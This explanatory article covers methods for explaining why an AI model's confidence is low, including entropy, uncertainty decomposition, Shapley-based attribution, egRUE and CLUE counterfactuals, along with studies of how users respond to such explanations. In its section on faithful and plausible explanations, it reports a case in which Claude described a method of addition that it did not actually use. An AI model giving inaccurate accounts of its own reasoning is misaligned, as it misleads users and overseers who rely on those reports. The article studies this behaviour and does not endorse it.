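# Explaining to users why an AI model's confidence has dropped

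## What does it mean for a model's confidence to drop, and what counts as explaining it?

A machine learning model that labels a scan or answers a question can usually also estimate how likely it is to be right in each case. An uncertainty explanation explains why that estimate is low in a particular case, in terms that the person relying on the output can use. Research on such explanations grew out of two older fields: uncertainty quantification, which measures a model's uncertainty, and explainable AI, which has mostly dealt with why a model gave its answer. The research covers classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels, and large language models, which write text.

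Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out. The chatbot could give a date in November 2001 with "55% confident" after it, write "probably November 2001", or give the date and add that release dates differ by country and the user did not name one. The user can learn to be careful from either the number or the hedge, though the hedge is less precise. Only the reason lets the user know what to do next, which is to name a country. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use this question as an example and argue that a chatbot should convey which possibilities it is unsure between, why it is unsure and what would settle the matter. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), similarly argues that users find numbers hard to act on because they leave out the source of the doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues still see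 a use for numbers when another program reads the output, because applying a threshold to a number is simpler than interpreting a sentence.

The reason matters more in a medical example from Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. Their lung-cancer screening model wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank, and its overall uncertainty was high, at 0.916. Their method divided that figure among the inputs and assigned 0.48, more than half, to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this objected that a yes-or-no entry was too crude and that a doctor must know how much the man smokes. The overall figure could not have prompted that objection. But the method only identified the entry, and the oncologist had to explain what was wrong with it.

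### Confidence and how to measure it

Confidence is a model's estimate of the chance that its output is correct. A classifier's confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to the labels. A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Verbal confidence is what the model states in its output, in words or as a number. Intrinsic confidence is what an observer infers from the model's behaviour or internals, for instance from how often repeated samples agree. The two can differ, so a drop in one may not appear in the other.

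A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Of a hundred diagnoses made at 70% confidence, about seventy should be correct. But a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case is also perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence never drops and tells a user nothing about which cases to check. Many models are not even calibrated, and Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that this makes a neural classifier's raw probabilities unreliable. An explanation of why such a score fell may therefore describe a change that has little to do with the chance of error.

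Many systems abstain, meaning they decline to answer, when their confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer answers and, if confidence tracks correctness, fewer mistakes among them. The heart-rhythm app on the Apple Watch is a familiar example of a system that can withhold a classification. In version 1, a loose watch or an unsupported arm could lead to the result "Inconclusive", which also covers heart conditions that the app cannot recognise. Version 2 has a separate result, "Poor Recording", for which Apple advises users to rest their arms on a table or in their lap and check the fit of the band.

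Predictive entropy is a measure of how spread out a model's probabilities are over the possible answers. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add the products and change the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

If a classifier assigns three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it assigns 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the entropy is 0.359 + 0.367 + 0.285, or about 1.01. The maximum for three labels is ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. By this measure, the second prediction is close to a blind guess, even though one label is much less likely than the other two. Entropy also ignores which label has which probability, so two predictions with an entropy of 1.01 may involve confusion between different labels.

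"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer. A model that is uncertain only about which phrasing to use will have high entropy over words, even though it is certain of the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend computing entropy over meanings wherever correctness depends on meaning.

### A drop compared with what?

The question "Why is the confidence low?" is incomplete until someone says what the confidence is being compared with. In *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Le (2023) includes the comparison by asking why a model that predicts an employee will leave the company is 70% confident instead of 40%.

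One common baseline is the typical input, in which case the explanation names what is unusual about this one. The lung-cancer method does roughly this. A second network reconstructs each patient's record from a compressed version, and because it does worse on records unlike those in the training data, its errors show which entries are unusual. If the baseline is a threshold, a good explanation names a change that would have moved the case across it, and can leave out everything else that was unusual. The baseline can also be the same case at an earlier time. Suppose the two sets of probabilities above belong to one patient before and after a blood test. The test result explains the rise in entropy from 0.39 to 1.01. The patient's age may be far more unusual, but it doesn't explain the rise because it was just as unusual before the test.

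So one low score can have three correct explanations that don't overlap. If an explanation doesn't state its baseline, readers may assume a different one.

### Where doubt comes from

An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable reading. Such requests are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous. Ambiguity is closely related to missing information, since the Harry Potter question is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a country. A workable distinction is to call a request ambiguous when the user knows the missing detail, and to say that information is missing when the detail is in a document the model has not seen.

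Evidence can also conflict, as when two search results give different figures. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) look for four forms of uncertainty inside language models: conflicting evidence, ambiguity, incompleteness, and a general doubt that points to no particular cause. The last category matters because a system that must always name a cause will name one even when its doubt is general.

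An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little text available. Poor input quality is a separate problem, because even a familiar kind of input can contain a bad reading. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) mention a gust of wind that disturbs a temperature reading and a sensor that drops data when its connection fails. They add that finding out which of these happened is outside the scope of the machine learning model they study. A model may detect that a reading is noisy without being able to identify the cause.

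The remaining cause is the model's own limited capability, where it has all the information and still cannot work out the answer. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) separated this cause from missing information by giving a model a question together with the documents that contain the answer. If the model still failed, they attributed the failure to limited capability. If it succeeded, they replaced some of the documents with others and attributed any new failure to missing information. To create ambiguous cases, they removed details from clear questions and checked that the model succeeded once it had the clarification. They then asked models to choose the right remedy for each case, which amounts to naming the cause. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recognised 76% of the ambiguous cases but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of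 those beyond its ability. It mostly attributed the difficulty to the question. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, the only document available concerns London, and the model asks whether the user means London. Much stronger models exist now, so these rates are out of date, but the example shows that a mistaken diagnosis can sound reasonable.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

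Textbooks divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness or noise, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it.

Computing the split requires a collection of models that all fit the training data, such as several copies trained separately. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures how much the models' predictions differ, is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two models and two labels. If each model gives both labels 50%, the total is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives the first label 100% and the other gives the second label 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still 0.69, but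 all of it is epistemic. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point with the example of a coin, where a single probability of one half could describe either a coin known to be fair or a coin about which nothing is known.

The causes above fit this scheme only loosely.

| Cause | Usual label | What can unsettle the label |
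|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Aleatoric | Asking the user what they meant |
| Missing information | Epistemic | Finding that no available source has the answer |
| Conflicting evidence | Aleatoric at that moment | Checking a further source |
| Unfamiliar input | Epistemic | Little, if more training data exists |
| Poor input quality | Aleatoric | Taking the reading again |
| Limits of the model | Disputed | Switching to a more capable kind of model |

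Uncertainty is only ever "irreducible" by particular means. A coin toss counts as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Sokol and colleagues observe that an extra feature can separate cases that used to overlap, but the model then needs more data to fit. For the smoker, as long as the record contains only "yes" or "no", data from a million more patients would not separate heavy smokers from light ones, but asking him how much he smokes would show which he is. The distinction is even less fixed in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a chatbot whose uncertainty is reducible as long as it can generate another question to ask, irreducible when it stops asking, and reducible again if it generates a new question.

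Researchers also dispute the definitions. When two models are each certain of opposite labels, those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement call it maximal. Others define it by how many models remain plausible, and call it close to minimal because only two are left. Experiments have not settled the dispute. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which made them nearly interchangeable in practice. Defining epistemic uncertainty as disagreement is also a problem for a deployed language model, which is usually a single model with no others to compare it with. Lin and colleagues warn that the formula, taken literally, then makes the epistemic part zero and counts ignorance as noise. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by varying one thing at a time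 (the wording of the question, the model's weights, or the random choices made while generating text) and measuring how much the meaning of the answers varies. These three sources of uncertainty still overlap in practice.

The distinction is still useful in practice, because ambiguity calls for a question to the user, while ignorance of a fact calls for a search or for handing the case to someone else. Lin and colleagues stress that a single score cannot show which is needed. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarifying a question removes doubt caused by its wording but has little effect on doubt caused by missing knowledge. A message that tells users who could reduce the doubt, and how, is more useful to them than one that calls it "irreducible".

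### Explaining the answer, explaining the doubt, doubting the explanation

Le's employee example shows the difference between explaining an answer and explaining the confidence in it. An explanation of the answer identifies a change that would flip it. The model predicted that a 25-year-old employee would leave, but it would have predicted "stay" had the employee been 45. An explanation of the confidence identifies a change that would raise or lower the confidence while the answer remains "leave". A daily rate of 400 instead of 300 would have lowered it to 40%. The two explanations name different features in this example, but they can also name the same one. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that an outlying value can both drive a prediction and cause the uncertainty about it, so it isn't safe to assume that whatever makes a model unsure also counts against its answer.

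Confusing an explanation of a model's answer with an explanation of its confidence can mislead users. Popular methods for explaining answers take the top prediction as given and ignore how close the alternatives scored. Cresswell warns that a tidy explanation of a very uncertain prediction can give users false confidence in it.

A third line of work, with a confusingly similar name, measures how uncertain an explanation itself is. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) gave models problems such as finding how many peaches Steven has if Jake has 17 and that is 11 fewer than Steven. They asked the model which words mattered most to its answer, then reworded the question and asked again. If the list of important words changes each time, the explanation is uncertain, even if the answer is always 28. They also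 asked the models how confident they were in their explanations, but the models nearly always reported high confidence, so these reports were of little use. A later paper with almost the same title, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025), uses a statistical method to produce sets of words that, on average, contain at least a chosen share of the true explanation.

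Explanations can also be uncertain because of their inputs. If a wine's alcohol reading may be off by a percentage point, the claim that alcohol raised its quality score by 2.5 may be off too. In an example from Wang, Zhang and Lim, adjusting for this cut the figure to 1.3. None of this explains why the model's answer is uncertain. Sokol and colleagues add that an explanation's uncertainty may not be directly linked to the model's, since many explanation methods introduce randomness of their own.

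### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a model's low confidence can be stable and easy to read but false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates the standard terms from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the model's behaviour.

A model's explanation of its answer can be clear without describing how the model reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from simple arithmetic. The company's researchers looked inside its model Claude while it added two numbers and found two processes running side by side, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method children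 learn at school, carrying the one. That method does give the right sum, but it isn't the one Claude used.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that a convincing explanation can hide the fact that it is unfaithful, and cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong. An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the world. In the yoga example, the London document may have caused the drop in confidence. "Are you referring to London?" would then reflect the cause quite well, but it would still lead the user to fix a question that had nothing wrong with it.

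## How can a system find which parts of the input lowered its confidence?

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. The parts, or features, can be entries in a medical record, words in a review or pixels in an image. Most methods score how much each feature contributed to the prediction, but uncertainty attribution scores how much each contributed to the model's uncertainty, so it can identify the entry or word that made the model less sure.

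Attributing a model's prediction to its inputs can give very different results from attributing its uncertainty. Suppose the average delivery time depends only on distance, while roadworks make delivery times vary more without changing the average. An attribution of the prediction would credit only distance, even though the roadworks are the reason the estimate is uncertain. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use a mathematical version of this case in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* to argue that uncertainty needs its own attributions.

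### Dividing up the entropy

Their method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the features, and what they divide is predictive entropy. Let v(S) be the entropy when the system knows only the features in the set S. If there are d features in total, feature j receives

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

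The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in entropy when j is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes φ(j) the average change over all the orders in which the features could be added. A positive value means that the feature lowered the model's confidence.

With two features, A and B, there are only two orders to average. Suppose the model chooses between two labels and its entropy behaves like this:

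| What the system knows | Entropy | Probabilities that would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.69 | 50% and 50% |
| A only | 0.40 | about 86% and 14% |
| B only | 0.65 | about 65% and 35% |
| A and B | 0.60 | about 71% and 29% |

A changes the entropy by −0.29 if it arrives first and by −0.05 if it arrives after B, so its average is −0.17. B changes the entropy by −0.04 if it arrives first and by +0.20 if it arrives after A, so its average is +0.08. The two averages add up to −0.09, the whole change from 0.69 to 0.60.

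B made the model less sure, but only in combination with A. On its own, B lowers the entropy slightly. This could happen if A were a typical symptom of a disease and B a normal blood test. Each is informative, but A suggests the disease and B suggests its absence. The score of +0.08 averages B's effect with and without A, so it doesn't show that the combination is the problem.

A model that expects a complete record can't run without B, so the system has to fill in values for whatever it is treating as unknown. It can then average the predictions and take the entropy of the result, or take the entropy of each prediction and average those. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a model predicts "yes" with certainty when a box is ticked and "no" with certainty when it isn't, and half of all records have the tick. The averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats,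 so by the first method, learning whether the box is ticked reduces the entropy by 0.69 nats. Each separate prediction has zero entropy, so by the second method the box contributes nothing.

Watson and colleagues work out the theory for both and average the entropies in their experiments. With averaged entropies, the scores add up to the difference between the entropy for this case and the average entropy over all cases. The baseline is therefore the typical case, which suits a user who asks why the model is less sure than usual.

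The same formula can divide up epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, given several versions of the model to compare. For handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues found that the epistemic scores corresponded to recognisable strokes. The odd angle of an 8 and its small lower loop raised the uncertainty, and the upper loop of a 9 lowered it. The aleatoric scores were more mixed across the image. In a film review, much of the entropy came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", which would also make a human reader hesitate.

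Agreement with a human reader makes an attribution plausible, but is weak evidence that it is faithful. Experiments in which researchers cause the doubt themselves provide better evidence. Researchers added noise to one randomly chosen feature in the test records of four standard datasets, and the method gave the altered feature large scores. In a synthetic test, five features affected only the average outcome and five others affected only its spread. The method gave the first five scores near zero for spread. When the researchers deleted half the data, the method still ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

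The method works with any type of model, whereas latent CLUE, a 2020 method that searches for a similar input on which the model would have high confidence, was designed for one family of neural networks. But the method can require a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. A model with 40 features has over 500 billion sets for each score, so practical versions sample a small fraction of them.

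### Wide intervals and forecasts with several parts

Entropy suits a model that picks from a list of labels. A model that predicts a number, such as a house price, often gives a range instead, and a wide range means low confidence. Conformal prediction builds the range from the model's errors on a set of cases that weren't used in training. It finds the size that, say, 90% of those errors don't exceed. If that is £20,000, a prediction of £300,000 becomes a range of £280,000 to £320,000. As long as new houses come from the same population as the ones set aside, such ranges contain the true price at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is.

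*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley formula to divide up the width of this range. The simple recipe above gives every house a range of the same width, so it can't explain why one house is harder to price than another. The paper therefore also uses versions that widen the range where errors tend to be larger. The formula can also divide up just the top of the range, which is more useful to someone who wants to know how high a river might rise.

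They also handle unknown features differently, training a new model on each set of features instead of filling in values. For a bike-rental dataset with 12 features, that means 4,096 models. In a test with 16 features, sampling made the calculation about ten times faster. Retraining avoids invented records, but the scores then partly describe models that nobody is using. A user who asks why this particular model is unsure learns how useful each feature is for training models of that type.

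Their results raise another difficulty, because a joint effect can reasonably be divided in more than one way. The Shapley value splits it equally among the features involved, while a proportional version gives more to features that have a large effect alone. On data about engagement with Facebook posts, the choice of rule and the choice of model could each change the ranking of the features. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest computing both rankings and treating disagreement as a sign that the case is complicated. That is sensible for an analyst, but a message to a user usually has room for only one or two causes, and the choice of rule may determine which ones appear.

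Some models make several predictions at once, such as a forecast for each part of a day. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining each prediction separately can miss a cause. For example, if two outcomes are each 50–50, their separate entropies add up to 1.39. If the outcomes always match, the entropy of the pair is only 0.69, because seeing one reveals the other. A feature that affects only whether they match doesn't affect either outcome alone, so a separate analysis of each gives that feature a score of zero.

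To find such features, Koenen and colleagues calculate scores for each output alone, for each output given the earlier ones, and for all of them together. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the separate scores shows how much a feature makes the outputs depend on one another. They tried this on a model that forecasts bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered uncertainty about the whole day but made the blocks much more dependent on one another. A manager planning staff for the whole day would need to know both, because a slow morning is then better evidence of how the afternoon will go.

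### egRUE and the smoker

The lung-cancer method described earlier, from Wang and colleagues, doesn't need to try out sets of features. It is called egRUE, short for Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate, and it works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the patient's record into a few numbers, which the model uses to make its prediction.
2. A decoder, trained on the same data, tries to rebuild the record from those numbers.
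3. For each feature, egRUE measures the gap between the real value and the rebuilt one.
4. It multiplies each gap by the feature's share of importance to the prediction. These shares add up to 1.

The result for each feature is its contribution, and the total is the uncertainty:

U = Σ w(j) × |x(j) − x̂(j)|

Here x(j) is the real value, x̂(j) the rebuilt value and w(j) the importance share. The shares come from Expected Gradients, an existing attribution method that measures how the prediction responds to each feature, using a sample of training records for comparison. Because of this weighting, a feature the model doesn't use contributes nothing to the explanation, however unusual its value.

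In the smoker's case, "Smoker: yes" accounted for 0.48 of the 0.916, followed by his sex at 0.24, alcohol at 0.11 and age at 0.07. His weight, blood pressure and diet contributed nothing, and the 11 remaining features together contributed 0.016. egRUE contributions can't be negative, so unlike Shapley values, they can't show which features raised the model's confidence.

A high score means the decoder rebuilt the entry badly and the prediction relied on that entry. The calculation doesn't measure whether "yes" or "no" is too crude a description of someone's smoking, so the oncologist's objection had to come from medical knowledge.

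egRUE takes about 0.002 seconds per case, roughly a fifth of the time needed by an ensemble of separately trained networks. It also explains its own measure of uncertainty, which isn't the model's predictive entropy. On the lung-cancer data the two were about equally good at separating wrong predictions from right ones. If you picked one of each at random, egRUE would rate the wrong one as more uncertain 83.5% of the time and entropy 81.4%, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. But two measures can be equally good overall and still disagree about a particular patient, and then egRUE would be explaining a doubt that the model's probabilities don't show.

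Wang and colleagues tested the explanations with five medical experts on a different task, identifying blood cells in microscope images. Each expert answered nine questions. The model was right with low uncertainty in three, wrong with high uncertainty in three, and wrong with low uncertainty in three. The experts first saw the image, the model's answer and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the answer. They then saw the explanation and reported whether it had changed their confidence in the model.

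When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses about wrong answers. The explanations tended to raise their confidence when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong and uncertain. When the model was wrong but confident, the effect was mixed. In four of those 15 responses, the expert became more confident in a wrong answer, and each time they said the explanation matched what they had found uncertain themselves.

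This looks more like a warning, though Wang and colleagues present it as reassuring. An explanation that agrees with an expert's doubts can make the model seem competent, so the expert may trust its answer more when they should trust it less. Five people are too few to show how often this happens. Everyone also saw the explanation second, so some of the changes may have come from looking at the image again.

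### Words that limit confidence

For text, the simplest method is to delete a word and measure how the model's confidence changes. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) describe a film review that a model correctly labelled positive with 69% confidence. Deleting "dreadful" and "hard" raised the confidence to 93%. They call such words "uncertain words" and present them alongside the words that best support the label. They tested two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, toxic comments and tweets by US senators, after improving the calibration of the models' confidence. A more elaborate version, which tests each word in 200 random subsets of the text, was generally better at finding words whose removal raised confidence.

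Many of the words associated with doubt make sense to a reader. "Great" supports a positive label and causes doubt about a negative one, and words like "not" and "no" often cause doubt without being important to any label. Others would puzzle people, such as "the", "a", "is" and "for", which were among the words most associated with doubt when BERT labelled tweets as Democratic.

Chen and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to assess the explanations, with five workers for each and 900 assessments in all. 71% preferred to see the uncertain words as well as the supporting ones. Workers judged that 72.6% of the uncertainty explanations identified words that largely limited the model's confidence. In a prediction test, workers guessed the model's label from the supporting words, then saw the uncertain words and guessed whether deleting them would raise its confidence. They did better on the uncertain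 words in nine of 12 comparisons, with accuracy between 60% and 90%, and all three exceptions involved the tweets.

The preference is useful evidence that people want this information. The prediction test is weaker than it looks, because the method chooses words that tend to raise the model's confidence when deleted. A worker who always said "yes" would usually be right, so a high score doesn't prove that the worker understood why the model's confidence was low.

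Deleting words often leaves broken sentences, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Feng and others in which models became more confident as their inputs lost words, even when the remaining words contained too little information to support the prediction. A rise in confidence may therefore be a reaction to strange text. Deletion also finds sources of doubt only among words that count against the label, so it would miss a feature that both drives a prediction and makes it uncertain. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* gives the example of a house's size when a model prices an unusually large one.

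Some interfaces for current language models also mark words, but in the answer instead of the question. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes one that shades each word of an answer in red according to how improbable it was when the model wrote it. A word with a probability of 0.3 gets an uncertainty score of 0.7. The shading shows users which parts of the answer to check, but not what in the question or the documents caused the uncertainty.

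The shading can mislead even as a guide to what to check. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) examines an example of reasoning in which a model wrote the word "At" with a probability of only 0.252. Under the formula above, "At" would score 0.748 and be shaded dark red. But the paper concludes, from the alternative words and how the text would have continued, that the reasoning was probably not in doubt at that point. The model could have said much the same thing in other words. A system that traced this low probability back to the input would explain a choice of phrasing rather than doubt about the reasoning.

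### How far to trust a highlighted feature

An attribution depends on how the system fills in the features it treats as unknown. If it hides a patient's sex and substitutes the value from another record, it may create a pregnant man, and the model's uncertainty about this impossible patient then counts towards the explanation for the real one. Watson and colleagues compared several ways of filling gaps on simulated data where they knew the correct scores. No method was best in every case, but methods that accounted for relationships between features did better when the features were strongly related. Koenen and colleagues add that the choice of method changes what a score means, as well as how accurate it is. Users would not be able to tell which method was used for the message they see.

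How uncertainty is measured also affects the quality of the explanation. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* tests an approach that runs a model many times with random parts switched off, scores each feature's contribution to each prediction, and attributes the uncertainty to the features whose scores vary most between runs. On wine-quality data, changing only how the parts were switched off changed how well the explanations did in tests of faithfulness.

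The same paper tested whether an explanation stays the same when the calculation is repeated on the same wine. With gradient-based attribution methods, the ranking of features hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.96 or higher. With SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values that relied on random sampling in this test, the correlation was about 0.01. The researchers expected this because random sampling breaks an assumption of this approach, so the result doesn't show that Shapley values are unreliable in general. It does show that a system can give a user one ranking of causes and then produce an almost unrelated one when it repeats the calculation on the same input.

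Explanations may also be least reliable when the model is uncertain, which is when people most want them. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model was trained on little data like the present case, an explanation of its prediction may be irrelevant because the model has learned little about such cases. They would withhold the list of important features and tell the user that the model lacks training data. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that epistemic uncertainty is strongly correlated with how stable and faithful explanations are, and uses that uncertainty to decide how much effort to put into explaining each case. Both papers deal with explanations of predictions, but uncertainty attributions use many of the same methods and probably share this weakness.

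Even a stable and faithful attribution doesn't show why a feature matters. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* uses the question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" to illustrate doubt caused by phrasing. If a system highlighted the date, users couldn't tell from that whether the model was sensitive to the phrasing or had never learned when the musical opened.

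The smoker's record has the same problem, because a score of 0.48 could have either of two causes. Someone may have ticked the wrong box, which the clinic can correct. Or the training data may have contained few smokers who were otherwise as healthy as he was, in which case there is nothing in his record to correct and his doctor should rely less on the model.

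## What would have to change for the model to become confident?

Feature attribution can show which part of an input contributes to a model's uncertainty, but not what change would remove it. In the smoker's case, his doctor couldn't use it to find out whether a "no" would have made the model confident. A counterfactual explanation addresses this kind of question by describing a changed version of the input on which the model would behave differently, usually the version that needs the smallest change. To explain uncertainty, it describes a version on which the model would be confident.

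### Latent CLUE

The simplest way to find such a change is to adjust the input in small steps that lower the model's entropy. This often goes wrong, because neural networks can react strongly to meaningless patterns. The search may end at the original image with some added noise that makes the model certain. With personal data, it may end at a person who could not exist. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is no use telling people they would have got a loan if their age had been −10.

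Their method, latent CLUE, uses a generative model to keep the candidates realistic. The generative model has an encoder and a decoder, as egRUE does. Latent CLUE changes the compressed input, or code, instead of the input itself. A decoder that has learned to draw handwritten digits will usually turn a slightly different code into another plausible digit. The search looks for the code z that minimises

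L(z) = H(z) + λ × D(z)

Here H(z) is the predictive entropy for the decoded input, D(z) is the total difference between the decoded input and the original, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. Suppose the original input has an entropy of 1.0. A change that lowers it to 0.2 with a penalty of 0.3 has a total of 0.5. A bigger change that lowers it to 0.1 with a penalty of 0.7 has a total of 0.8. The search selects the first because its total is lower, although it leaves the model slightly less confident. The search starts from the original input's code and takes at most 35 steps.

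The generative model can distort the explanation. When Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain digits through a small encoder and decoder, the entropy fell considerably before any search began. The small decoder couldn't reproduce the digits' odd features, so the counterfactuals included changes unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty. Larger generative models reduced the problem, but a user looking at a single explanation couldn't tell which changes came from the decoder.

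A fall in entropy doesn't prove that a change removed a real ambiguity, since noise can lower entropy too. To test whether changes removed real ambiguity, the researchers trained a second generative model on real data, used it to produce artificial cases, and trained the classifier on those. They could then use the second generative model to calculate each counterfactual's true ambiguity, which would not fall if a change only exploited a quirk of the classifier.

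They compared latent CLUE with two alternatives. One takes a single step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest, and the other replaces some features with typical values. Each method was scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), with better scores for removing a lot of uncertainty through small changes. Latent CLUE came first outright in four of ten comparisons, and the replacement method in another four. On handwritten digits, latent CLUE scored 0.26 and 0.27 for the two kinds of uncertainty, against 0.38 and 0.50 for the replacement method. The replacement method did better on law students' records, which had only four features.

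The user study tested whether counterfactuals help people predict when a model will be uncertain. Participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then judged whether it would be certain about a third. In one question about reoffending, the uncertain case was a white man under 25 with one prior conviction, and the certain case was a black man under 25 with none. Forty graduate students in machine learning, in four groups of ten, answered 18 questions each. The groups differed in how the researchers obtained the certain case.

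| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Latent CLUE | 82.2% |
| Another person's choice of a similar case | 62.2% |
| Random choice | 61.7% |
| Single step that lowers uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

The single-step method did worse than random examples and barely better than chance, so a poor counterfactual can be less useful than an arbitrary comparison. Latent CLUE's lead is large for a study of this size. But the participants knew far more about machine learning than most users do, and they only had to predict the model's uncertainty, not make a decision with the model's help.

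### Several answers, and faster ones

Often, any of several small changes would make a model confident. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) shows an unclear digit that could easily become either a clear 7 or a clear 9. Latent CLUE normally returns one counterfactual, and a user who saw only the 7 might think the model had rated 7 as more likely. Its creators had suggested running the search several times from slightly different starting points, but Ley and colleagues found that this could keep returning to the same region or stray too far from the original. They also objected that it took 4.68 seconds of processor time per digit.

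The first response, δ-CLUE, starts searches from many random points and keeps each one within a distance δ of the original input's code. Many of the resulting counterfactuals were near-duplicates, so a second version, ∇-CLUE, searches for a set of counterfactuals at once and rewards differences among them. It achieves the same variety with fewer counterfactuals, and the model is only slightly less certain about them.

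GLAM-CLUE reduces the computing time by learning a single shift that turns the codes of uncertain 4s into codes of certain 4s. It then applies that shift to each new uncertain 4. After about 18 seconds of training, it takes 0.024 seconds per digit, roughly 200 times faster than the original search. Ley and colleagues intend it as a summary for people who audit a model. It is less suitable for explaining a single case to a user, because every uncertain 4 gets the same shift, regardless of its peculiarities. The researchers didn't test any of the three methods with users.

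### Counterfactuals of a confidence score

Users are more likely to see a confidence score than an entropy. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, look for a small change that moves the score past a threshold T while the predicted label stays the same. If x is the original input, x′ the changed one and U the confidence score, they minimise

‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|

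The first term measures the size of the change, with each feature scaled by how much it normally varies. The second keeps the new score close to the threshold. Two further conditions require the score to cross the threshold and the label to stay the same. The main version of Latent CLUE has no condition on the label.

The score in these experiments is the gap between the two highest probabilities, not the probability of the predicted label. With two labels, a score of 40% means the model gives its answer a probability of 70%. A user who mistook 40% for the chance of a correct answer would conclude that the other label was more likely.

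In one example, the model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, with a score of 57.8%. The score would be 42.1% if he were a skilled specialist and 30.1% if he were a manager, but the predicted label would stay the same. The example-based version of the explanation lists these alternatives in a table beside the original, and a table can also show several features changing together. Each graph in the graphical version covers only one feature, but it plots the score against every value of that feature, which makes the highest and lowest points easy to find.

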